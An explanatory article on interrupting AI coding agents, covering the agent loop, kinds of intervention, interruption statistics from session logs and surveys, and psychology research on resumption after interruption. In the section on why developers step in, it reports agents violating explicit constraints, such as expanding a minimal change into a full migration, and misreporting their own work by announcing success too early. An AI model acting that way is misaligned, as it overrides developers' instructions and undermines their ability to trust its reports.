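# When and How to Interrupt a Working AI Coding Agent: What Research on Interruption Implies

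## What does it mean to interrupt a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, receives the result, and chooses again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. After a developer types a request, the agent may work for a few seconds or several hours without further input. The developer can watch, do something else, or step in, which can rescue work that has gone wrong or disrupt work that was going well. The agent can also interrupt the developer by stopping to ask for permission. Much of the vocabulary for describing interruptions comes from psychologists, who have studied interrupted people since the 1920s.

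### One short task

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, follows an agent through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first outputs a request to run the project's tests, and three fail. It then requests to read two files, the code and its tests. Next it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Last, it writes the user a short report, which ends the loop because it contains no request for an action.

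A coding agent's model can only produce text, so it outputs a request for each action it selects. A program around the model, called the harness, takes each request, enforces the developer's permissions, runs the action and passes the output back. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, separates three layers, in which the model chooses the action, the harness checks and routes the request, and the operating system does the work. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, so a person or another program can intervene between the model's choice and its effect.

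A step is one round of the loop, made up of some reasoning, one action and its result. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user message and stopping, so the whole auth.ts task is one turn. Anthropic's guide instead calls each round trip a turn and counts four in this task, but Anthropic's glossary uses "turn" for the whole span, as does *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's agent by one of its engineers. The wider sense is more useful here because a single turn may contain hundreds of actions, and most interventions happen during a turn.

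The model keeps no memory between steps. In Codex, Bolin explains, the harness resends the conversation at every step (the instructions, the user's messages, and the earlier actions and their results). The context window is the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call. People also use the term for the text itself. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces it with something shorter, a process called compaction, and may drop early details. Apart from stopping the agent or removing its tools, the only way to change what the model does next is to change the text it receives.

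### Ways to step in

An intervention is any act by a person or a monitor that changes what a working agent does next. (A monitor is a separate model that reads the agent's work as it happens and may step in.) The main kinds are these:

- Denying an action: the harness refuses to run it, and the model receives a rejection message where the result would have been.
- A hard stop: the current generation or action ends at once.
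- A steering message: the user writes to the agent while it works, and the harness delivers the message without ending the turn.
- Editing the files oneself: the developer changes the code while the agent is still working on it.
- Returning to a checkpoint: the developer restores a saved state of the files, the conversation or both.

Suppose that in the auth.ts task the model misreads the failures and asks to rewrite the tests instead of the code. The developer can refuse the edit, after which, according to Anthropic's guide, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The developer can instead press Escape, which in Claude Code also cancels a running command and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. Or the developer can type "leave the tests alone" and let the agent carry on. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a manual for building on its Copilot agent,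 distinguishes this kind of message from a queued one, which waits until the turn is over and then starts a new turn. "After this, also fix the tests" belongs in the queue and hardly counts as an intervention, because it adds work for later without changing the current work.

The developer might also open auth.ts and repair the faulty line by hand. The conversation would then describe an outdated version of the file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a partial remedy, in which the harness adds a note to the conversation when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk.

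If the agent has already made a bad edit, the developer can return to a checkpoint. Claude Code saves one at each user prompt and lets the developer restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code leaves a conversation that describes edits no longer in the files, while restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the files that the model has no record of making. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo changes the agent made by running shell commands, and no local snapshot can undo a change to a remote database.

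### Which of these are interruptions?

Researchers commonly define an interruption as suspending a task before it is complete, with the intent of returning to finish it.

A hard stop followed by "carry on" passes this test easily. So does a permission request that the developer approves, since the agent waits and then does what it was going to do. A side question in the middle of a task ("what does this function return?") is closest to what psychologists study, because the agent leaves one job, does another and comes back.

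Corrections fit the strict definition of an interruption less well. In one of GitHub's examples, a user asks an agent to rebuild a login module around sessions, then tells it mid-task to use JWT tokens instead (a different way of keeping a user logged in). The agent resumes work, but on a different task. It is also hardly suspended, since the harness inserts the message between two steps. Denying an action leaves the goal unchanged but rules out one way of reaching it. Editing the files by hand suspends nothing, and returning to a checkpoint discards some of the work that an interruption in the strict sense would only have paused.

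A correction interrupts the agent's work and also gives it new information about what the work should be. If the agent does worse afterward, the interruption may be the cause, the revised task may be harder, or the agent may already have been failing, which prompted the correction. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare the corrected agent with one that resumes after a pause with no new information, and with one that had the revised instructions from the start.

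Other definitions are looser. McFarlane (1997), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, surveyed several fields and defined interruption as "the process of coordinating abrupt changes in people's activities". This definition doesn't require a return to the original task, so it would include correcting an agent if it weren't limited to people. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, quote a broader definition from Cooper and Franks, who describe an interruption as "any disturbance to the normal functioning of a process in a system". That covers software, but also a full disk or a dropped network connection. McFarlane disclaimed any "true" definition and asked only that a definition be useful. The narrow definition is useful because it isolates the disruption caused by the break itself, and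 "intervention" can cover the rest. In everyday speech, "interrupting an agent" usually means a hard stop or a steering message, whichever definition they satisfy.

### The timeline of an interrupted task

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into stages, using the example of a phone that rings while two colleagues are talking. The ring is the alert. The interruption lag is the short interval between the alert and the call, when one can finish a sentence or promise to come back. The call follows. The resumption lag is the time from the end of the interruption to the first action on the original task. The table shows this example alongside two from work with a coding agent.

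| Stage | Phone call during a conversation | Agent asks a developer for permission | Developer stops an agent to ask a side question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The phone rings | A notification appears | None |
| Interruption lag | Finishing a sentence | Finishing a line of code | None |
| Switch | Picking up the phone | Turning to the agent's window | The harness cancels the current action |
| Interruption | The call | Reading the request and deciding | Answering the question |
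| Resumption | Finding the thread of the conversation | First action back on the developer's own work | First action back on the original task |

The last column includes no warning. A person can use the interruption lag to make a mental note of where to pick up again, but an agent that someone stops outright has no such interval. A steering message doesn't provide one either. It may sit in the harness's queue while a command finishes, but the model can't prepare for it during that time because it hasn't received the message yet.

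People can also deliberately ignore an interruption or fail to notice it, and McFarlane and Latorella include both among the possible responses. A model cannot ignore a hard stop, because the harness carries it out, but it can receive a steering message and fail to act on it. To the developer, this may look much the same as not having noticed the message.

An alert can arrive at any point in the original task, but some points are more natural places to pause. A breakpoint is a boundary between two units of work. Iqbal and Bailey (2007) distinguish fine, medium and coarse breakpoints by how different the work is on either side. For someone editing documents, moving to another paragraph might be a fine breakpoint and moving to another document a medium one. By rough analogy, the auth.ts task would have a fine breakpoint between reading the first and second files, a medium one between working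 out the cause and starting the repair, and a coarse one after the final passing test run.

### Who interrupts whom

Coding agents belong to the tradition of mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the software may take the lead and each can interrupt the other. By contrast, software that can only wait for commands never interrupts anyone. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of short essays from 1999, describes this kind of interaction as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. One example there is AIDE, a program that suggested next steps to someone exploring a dataset and also took direction from that person. Jiang and Arkin (2015), writing about robots, still found no consensus on a definition. Most of the difficulty is in judging the most appropriate time, which depends on who is interrupting.

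When a person interrupts an agent, the agent loses progress or has to take extra steps. Someone also had to watch the agent closely enough to notice the mistake, which left them less attention for other things.

A monitor can interrupt an agent without a person watching. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it flags as risky, such as actions that go beyond what the user asked for. If it wrongly blocks an action, it obstructs good work, and the developer may never find out. A second model can also read along without interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes an optional feature in which a side agent occasionally rereads the conversation and shows the developer a note about anything they may have missed. The main agent doesn't receive the note unless the developer passes it on, so the note interrupts the developer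 rather than the agent.

An agent can also interrupt a person through a check-in, a pause it makes to ask a question, report or request approval. McFarlane pointed out in 1997 that a system that works on its own for long stretches frees its user to do other things, so it has to interrupt those things whenever it needs to communicate. He thought designers had neglected this kind of interaction, not that it was bad in itself. A check-in delays the agent while it waits for an answer. It also breaks the person's concentration, which a log of the agent's work will not show.

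### Why findings about people do not simply carry over

Research on interrupted people applies more or less directly to check-ins, because the developer who receives a permission request is a person. It applies less directly to an interrupted model. According to Trafton and colleagues, people lose their place because a suspended goal fades from memory unless they rehearse it or something reminds them of it. The agent loop has no equivalent of this fading. The harness supplies the conversation afresh at each step, and the text is the same after a weekend as after ten seconds unless it has been added to or compacted.

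Interrupting a model can still cause problems. After a correction, the context window holds the original request, half-finished work towards it and an instruction that contradicts part of it, and the model has to continue from all three. A long digression brings compaction closer. A hard stop can leave a command half done, and a colleague may change the same files while the conversation is paused. So if longer interruptions turned out to harm both people and agents, the reasons could well be unrelated, and a remedy that works for one might not help the other.

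The stages and terms still apply to an agent, but the measurements may need different units. Psychologists measure a person's resumption lag in seconds. An agent's lag in seconds depends heavily on the speed of its hardware and of the commands it runs, so the number of steps it spends rereading files before it returns to the original task is probably a better measure of how much the interruption disrupted its work.

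## How often do developers interrupt their agents, and for what reasons?

Developers stop a working agent in roughly one turn in twenty, or one in eleven if they have a lot of experience with it. Far more often, they let the turn finish and then object to the result. Most of the evidence comes from logs of real coding sessions, which record what developers typed but not why, or what they were paying attention to. A survey gives some of their reasons.

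### Interruption rates

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most data, covering Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, so they had Claude classify them and worked from the totals. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat.

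Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so that is very roughly one interruption every three to five sessions. Developers probably interrupt long jobs more often than the per-turn rate suggests, because half of all turns end within 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop it.

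*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in a public dataset, where users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The sessions came from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that logs coding agents and publishes the logs alongside the code. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions containing 229,000 user prompts. In one case, a developer asked for an update to a README file and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

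Baumann and colleagues also counted pushback. They defined this as a message, sent after the agent's turn has ended, that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. About 46% of prompts were followed by pushback, ten times the interruption rate. The 46% is approximate because a language model labelled the messages, and in a test its labels for whether a message was pushback matched human labels 79% of the time. The sample is also narrow, since it comes from 589 early adopters and about 16% of the sessions are from Entire's own code repository.

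Many interruptions come just after the agent submits a plan for approval. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent must do this before changing any code. Plan submissions make up 0.1% of all actions in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Some of these may not be true interruptions, since the agent already needed the developer's consent to continue.

The two datasets differ on whether people stop agents more often than agents stop themselves. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that the gap widened as tasks got harder. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. (The study's summary, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, instead uses "more than twice as often" to compare Claude's questions with human interruptions.)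 In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which was less often than users interrupted it. The results may differ because the users were different or because the studies counted differently. If Baumann and colleagues counted only uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool, as their example suggests, they missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary text.

### Why developers step in

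Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The table gives the most common reasons on each side.

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
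| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 5% of interruptions happen because the user changed their mind mid-task, as in GitHub's example of switching from sessions to JWT tokens. In another 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to take over, which doesn't mean the agent had failed. The user reasons in the table add up to 68%, and Anthropic does not break down the rest.

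*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer had stepped in because the agent was about to modify files it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky command (34%). These percentages are shares of developers, whereas Anthropic's are shares of interruptions, so a developer who stops a risky command once a month counts the same here as one who does it every day.

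Wu and colleagues also asked developers when they wanted the agent to pause and check in. Most wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). To some extent, developers wanted check-ins for the kinds of problems they had intervened over. Of those who had intervened over a misunderstood task, 66% wanted the agent to pause at ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had intervened over excessive time or cost, 63% wanted a check-in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Intervening over risky commands did not predict wanting any particular check-in.

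*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly answers how much of this is the developer's fault for giving vague instructions. The study covers 20,574 logged sessions, including 5,785 from an early release of SWE-chat. The researchers used a language model to find episodes of "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. The model found 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

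In 38% of the episodes the agent had violated an explicit constraint, for instance by turning a minimal database change into a full migration. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. An episode can fall under several headings. The labels for causes are less reliable, matching the experts' judgment 72% of the time. By those labels, 36% of episodes happened because the agent didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 15% because the instruction itself was unclear. Many corrections therefore give the agent little new information. This affects how to measure what an interruption does to an agent, because repeating a constraint is a different treatment from supplying a missing fact.

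The errors also varied by setting. Violated constraints made up 49% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32% in code editors, while faulty code made up 8% and 23%, respectively. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups used different agents for different tasks. Over time, misalignment per user message fell, but violated constraints and inaccurate reports became a larger share of the remaining misalignment.

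### Approving without looking closely

Developers can supervise an agent by watching it or by approving its actions one at a time. In the survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 61% is less worrying than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues counted anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For single types, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is also reasonable. It is harder to dismiss the finding that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning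 practices involving agents were more likely to approve something without close review (70% against 43%). The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents.

Many Claude Code users run whole sessions without approving individual actions. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

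### Have experienced users moved from approval to monitoring?

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more turns. Anthropic attributes this to a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to stop the agent partway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but at least four other explanations fit both trends.

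The most experienced users in Anthropic's curves may have interrupted often from the beginning. The curves include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who rarely interrupted may have used the product less and never reached that many sessions. In the survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%, which gives this explanation some support.

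Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic raises this possibility, and interruptions rise with task complexity in its data.

Permission settings could account for much of the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code asks for permission by default, and users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who turn the requests off may be tired of clicking rather than planning to watch the agent more closely. The newer classifier-based auto mode will make later comparisons harder to interpret.

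The remaining explanation is that longer turns give users more chances to interrupt, even if their habits stay the same. In Anthropic's study of expertise, which covers about 400,000 sessions, a prompt set off about 5 actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. Expertise at a task is not the same as long experience with the tool, so this is only an illustration. But if turns grew by that much with experience, interrupting 5% of the short turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% of the long ones would mean one per 133, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action.

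The survey doesn't establish whether experienced users watch their agents more closely either. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, but they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Wu and colleagues mention a possible shift of attention from approval to monitoring, which they leave for others to test. A proper test would follow the same people before and after they turned on automatic approval, and compare turns of similar length and difficulty. Until then, we can say that experienced Claude Code users interrupt a larger share of turns, but not that they are watching more closely.

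### Did the interruption help?

Whether an interruption helped depends on what the agent would have done without it, but a log records only what happened. Comparing sessions with and without interventions does not solve this problem.

Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project can merge or turn down) written by GitHub's Copilot agent. In 58% of them, no developer sent the agent back to work with a comment. Projects merged 62% of those and 78% of the rest. This difference doesn't establish that commenting helps, because developers may save their comments for work that is already worth fixing and close the hopeless cases without a word. Some also assigned the same issue to Copilot several times, which leaves discarded attempts among the unmerged pull requests. The comments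 came between rounds of work, so they resemble pushback more than interruption.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff point the other way. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed fewer interventions because it had improved, so the figures are not evidence that the interventions had been doing harm.

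Tang and colleagues report that 91% of visible resolutions came only after the developer pushed back, but this is weak evidence that agents almost never fix their own mistakes. The logs showed a resolution in only 9% of episodes, so resolutions after pushback occurred in about one episode in twelve. The study's definition of an episode also requires a correction from the developer, which would normally exclude mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained. Mistakes that developers fixed by hand without telling the agent are missing as well.

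SWE-chat may leave out sessions in which the developer threw everything away, because Entire publishes a session only if the developer commits some work. Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common patterns was a user interrupting before the agent had produced anything useful. A low rating is fair as a measure of whether the agent finished the job, but it doesn't measure whether the developer was right to interrupt. If a run is going to fail, stopping it early may be the best decision.

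Turns without an interruption are ambiguous too. The developer may have followed every step and been satisfied, or may not have been watching. To measure an interruption's effect, researchers have to start from the same point in the same run and let the agent continue both with and without it.

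## What does an interruption cost a person?

Psychologists measure the effects of an interruption by interrupting volunteers at moments the psychologists choose, then comparing the next action with uninterrupted actions. In simple computer tasks, an interruption usually delays the next action by between half a second and a few seconds. People also lose their place in a sequence of steps more often after an interruption. Programmers who return to their code often take many minutes to start editing it, though it is unclear how much of that time is due to the interruption.

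### Why people lose their place

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) sets out the theory behind most of these experiments. A goal here is an intention, such as "add the missing null check". The paper treats goals as ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with each other. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps goals in a stack, as a computer program might, so that finishing one goal brings back the previous one intact.

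A goal's activation represents how readily memory will supply it. When someone wonders what they were doing, memory supplies whichever goal is most active at that moment. In its simplest form, which leaves out the effect of reminders, the equation for activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

- m is the goal's activation.
- n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal from memory.
- T is the time since they first formed the goal, here in seconds.
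- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a developer concentrates on a goal for one second. In the model, the developer can retrieve the goal about once every tenth of a second, so n is 10, T is 1 and the activation is ln 10, or about 2.3. Then a colleague asks a question and the developer stops thinking about the goal. Since n stays at 10 while T grows, activation drops to 1.6 when the goal is 4 seconds old, 0.9 at 16 seconds and 0.2 at 64 seconds. Activation falls by ln 2, or about 0.7, each time the goal's age quadruples.

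Longer interruptions should therefore do more harm, but each extra second should add less harm than the one before. In the example, activation falls as much in the 12 seconds between the second and third figures as in the next 48 seconds.

A demanding interruption should do more harm than an easy one of the same length, because it leaves less opportunity to rehearse the goal. If the developer retrieves the goal another ten times by the 16-second mark, n doubles to 20 and activation returns to 1.6. A warning should also help, because it gives the developer time to rehearse before the interruption starts. Trafton and colleagues consider the equation a reasonable simplification for up to a few tens of seconds, so it shouldn't be applied to much longer breaks.

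Fading matters more because the goal competes with other goals. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. A goal above that level will usually direct what the person does, but activation fluctuates randomly, so a weaker goal sometimes does instead. A strongly rehearsed goal becomes a strong competitor once it is finished, so rehearsing every goal as much as possible wouldn't solve the problem.

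After an interruption, the goal of the interrupting task has the advantage of being more recent than the suspended goal. According to the theory, the suspended goal needs a cue to overtake it. A cue is something the person sees or thinks of that they associate with the suspended goal. The person must have attended to the cue and the goal together before the interruption, and the cue must be available again afterward. A cue works better if it isn't associated with many other goals. For a developer who was fixing a bug, the bug's error message would be a better cue than an editor window they use for everything.

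### Longer and more demanding interruptions

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested the predictions about length and difficulty. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer switched them to another task and back. In the first experiment, 12 students followed a moving target with the mouse during interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, about 0.6 seconds longer than the 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted trials.

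The second experiment included longer interruptions, up to 58 seconds. The resumption lag rose quickly with interruption length at first, then began to level off when interruptions were between 13 and 23 seconds long. A logarithmic curve fits the averages closely and gives a lag of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.6 seconds after 23 seconds and 1.8 seconds after 58 seconds.

In the third experiment, Monk and colleagues gave three groups of 12 students interruptions that differed in difficulty. One group saw a blank screen, and another followed the moving target. The third heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the letter they had just heard.

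| Activity during the interruption | Average resumption lag | Added lag per extra second of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 seconds | 11 milliseconds |
| Following a target | 1.61 seconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Comparing letters | 1.79 seconds | 39 milliseconds |

These results mostly fit the theory. The hardest task produced the longest lags and the steepest increase as interruptions got longer, as expected if it prevented rehearsal. However, the effect of duration in the target-following group was not statistically reliable this time. The students with a blank screen were also slower after longer interruptions, even though nothing stopped them from rehearsing.

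Hodgetts and Jones (2006) had already found both effects in a different task, the Tower of London puzzle. Earlier researchers often found no effect of duration. In a 1989 study by Gillie and Broadbent, neither a 30-second interruption nor one of almost three minutes hurt performance in a computer game. Monk and colleagues point out that both lengths lie on the flat part of the curve, and that Gillie and Broadbent measured performance over longer stretches of the task rather than the first action. The second point also suggests that a half-second delay may be too small to matter in most work.

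### A few seconds' warning

Trafton and colleagues tested whether a warning before an interruption helps. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned missions for simulated tanks, and the computer interrupted each of them 30 times with an aircraft-classification task that lasted about 30 seconds. Eight got an 8-second warning, during which the keyboard and mouse stopped working, and nine got none. The participants thought aloud, so the researchers could count how often they prepared to resume.

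People with a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for people without one. Most of this preparation was about what to do next ("adjust the munitions"), and less of it was about what they had just been doing. In the first of three 20-minute sessions, the warned group resumed about 4 seconds faster. By the second session there was no reliable difference, because the group without warnings had learned to resume faster.

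Trafton and colleagues acknowledge that an 8-second pause isn't worthwhile if it saves only 4 seconds. They argue, based on the theory, that a pause of one or two seconds should work equally well, but they didn't test one. The experiment may also exaggerate the usual benefit of preparing, because the software moved the mouse pointer and deactivated the windows during each interruption, removing some of the cues people normally rely on.

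### Interruptions of three seconds

A person can resume almost immediately and still do the wrong thing. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order, which the word UNRAVEL helped them remember. At each step, the students made a simple judgment about what was on the screen, such as whether a character was red or yellow. The screen didn't show which step came next, so they had to remember their place. Occasionally, they were interrupted and had to type a few characters before continuing.

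Interruptions that averaged 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which students made sequence errors on the next step, from 1.8% to 5.8%. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds roughly doubled it, from 2.0% to 4.3%. After an interruption, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, while skipping was more common in uninterrupted work. The interruptions had no effect on how well students performed the step they chose.

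The shorter interruptions caused no measurable delay, so measuring only the resumption lag would have made them look harmless. They also lasted about as long as an ordinary step of the task, so fading with time can't fully explain their effect. Altmann and colleagues suggest that shifting attention, even briefly, cuts off the activation that normally flows from one step to the next.

In all of these experiments, the computer put people back on the original task, but outside the laboratory they have to remember to return to it. *A Task Interrupted Becomes A Prospective Task* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2003) argues that an interruption gives people a new task to remember, which is to resume the old one when the interruption ends. People may never consciously form that intention. A 1995 observational study of office work found that people did not resume about 40% of interrupted tasks, although some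 may no longer have needed doing.

### How long do programmers take to resume?

Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* analysed recordings of almost 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers, most of them from 2005. It measured "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first code edit. Among sessions with edits, the lag was under a minute in only 10% and over half an hour in about 30%.

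Programmers usually visited other parts of the program before changing anything. In the part of the data that recorded movement through the code in detail, they made their first edit without doing so in only 7.5% of sessions. In 17% of sessions, the first edit was in the method (a named block of code) they had edited last, and about a third of those edits came within a minute. As other reminders, programmers used a list of errors and warnings in 9% of sessions, a task list in 9%, and the history of changes in 4%.

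Edit lag is a much looser measure than resumption lag. Parnin and Rugaber started a new session whenever the programmer had done nothing in the editor for 15 minutes, so shorter interruptions don't appear. They didn't know why the programmer had stopped or whether the programmer came back to the same task. Someone who reads code for half an hour before editing may be investigating a new bug. Parnin and Rugaber therefore describe their figures as upper bounds on resumption time.

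Cues seem to help programmers. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) reports that the 371 programmers it surveyed relied heavily on notes to resume their work. In a laboratory test, programmers who also had an automatic record of their recent activity completed interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those who had only their notes.

*Breaking the Flow* (Ma, Huang and Leach, 2024) reports a more recent experiment on interruptions of known types. Twenty computer science students wrote, interpreted and reviewed code while messages popped up on the screen and people came into the room with questions. When the students were interpreting code, two pop-ups that appeared to come from the professor in charge each added almost three minutes to a problem. Visits in person had no significant effect on the time spent on a problem, excluding the visits themselves.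 Interruptions added almost four minutes to the easiest problem, more than doubling the time it took, but had no reliable effect on the two harder ones.

These numbers are unreliable. The paper gives the same estimate, 164.5 seconds, for both pop-ups, and for one of them the estimate and its standard error don't match the reported p-value. In the code review task, students who received both an advertisement and a visitor finished half an hour sooner than students who received only the advertisement. With 20 students divided among many combinations of interruptions, chance is a more likely explanation for that difference than the visitor. The study is too small to establish how long interruptions delay programmers, although Shape of Code's *A paper to forget about* (2024) is harsh in dismissing the results as vacuous.

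In a diary study reported in *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023), software engineers could stay absorbed in their work through interruptions that were quick or easy to deal with. The interruptions that ended their concentration were mostly about something unrelated or required a longer shift of focus.

### Where does the figure of 23 minutes come from?

Many articles state that it takes about 23 minutes to get back to a task after an interruption. The number comes from Gloria Mark, who studies how people work with computers. In a 2006 Gallup interview, she said that people resumed interrupted work after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. She was describing office workers whom researchers had observed at work, and the average covered only work they resumed the same day. A 2005 paper by Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris, *No Task Left Behind?*,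 gives an average of about 25 minutes.

The researchers measured how long people were away from a task, and people typically worked on about two other things before returning. If someone left a report to spend 20 minutes on an urgent request, answered an email and then resumed the report at full speed, the average would include the whole absence of more than 20 minutes. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long people need to regain their concentration once they return.

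The equivalent figure for programmers is 10 to 15 minutes. The essay *Programmer Interrupted* gives this as the time a programmer takes to start editing after an interruption, based on about 10,000 recorded sessions, and mentions that interviews with programmers produced a similar number. This figure is open to the same objections as Parnin and Rugaber's edit lag. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* attributes it to Ma and colleagues, but their paper reports no such result.

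### Can interruptions make people faster?

In another study by Mark, with Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke, interrupted people finished sooner but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), 48 students answered a set of emails, and the researchers interrupted some of them with questions by telephone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, the students took about 23 minutes without interruptions and 20 to 21 minutes with them, and the quality of their work did not differ. (The match with the other 23-minute figure is a coincidence, but it may be one reason writers often cite this paper for that figure.)

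Monk and colleagues found something similar. Students were slow to make the first click after an interruption, but otherwise took 0.51 seconds between clicks in interrupted trials, compared with 0.95 seconds in uninterrupted trials. They may have hurried because they expected to lose the screen again. Other researchers have found that interruptions help people make simple decisions but hinder complex ones, and that a short break restores attention during a monotonous task.

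These findings are consistent with the evidence on resumption lag, since a person can be slow to restart and then work quickly enough to make up for it. Adding up resumption lags may therefore overestimate the time lost over a whole task. The email task was short, though, and a student who works harder for 20 minutes may not be able to do so for eight hours.

Stress is also difficult to measure. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, students rated in-person interruptions as 1.4 points more stressful than pop-ups on a five-point scale, but the variation in their heartbeats suggested that these interruptions relaxed them, possibly because talking changes how people breathe, which also affects the heartbeat.

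### The developer who supervises an agent

None of these experiments involved a coding agent. The closest match is a permission request that arrives while the developer is working on something else. Approving it may take only three seconds, but interruptions of that length were enough to make students lose their place. A developer halfway through a manual deployment could repeat or miss a step without noticing any delay. Taking a second or two to note the next step before turning to the request might prevent this. Requests that arrive at a breakpoint in the developer's work should also be less disruptive.

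The developer may also make a worse decision about the request. *Tasks Interrupted* reports that people who expect to be short of time when they return to a suspended task keep thinking about it and do worse on whatever interrupted them. A developer under deadline pressure might therefore approve a risky command because they are still thinking about their own code. In the same study, planning how to resume reduced the problem.

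Developers also interrupt themselves to check on the agent. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Abad et al., 2018) found that developers' self-interruptions were more disruptive than interruptions from outside. The analysis was retrospective, so this result may partly reflect developers switching tasks when the work is already going badly. Still, it is a reason to doubt that developers will be disturbed less if they silence all notifications and check the agent whenever they like.

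Stopping or correcting the agent can require the developer to switch tasks twice, first to work out what the agent has been doing and later to find their place again in their own task. The first switch may be harder. Someone who returns to their own code can look for the last thing they edited, but an agent may have changed a dozen files since the developer last looked, so remembering the earlier state is of limited help. A developer who watches the agent throughout avoids both switches but does no other work.

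## What does an interruption cost an agent?

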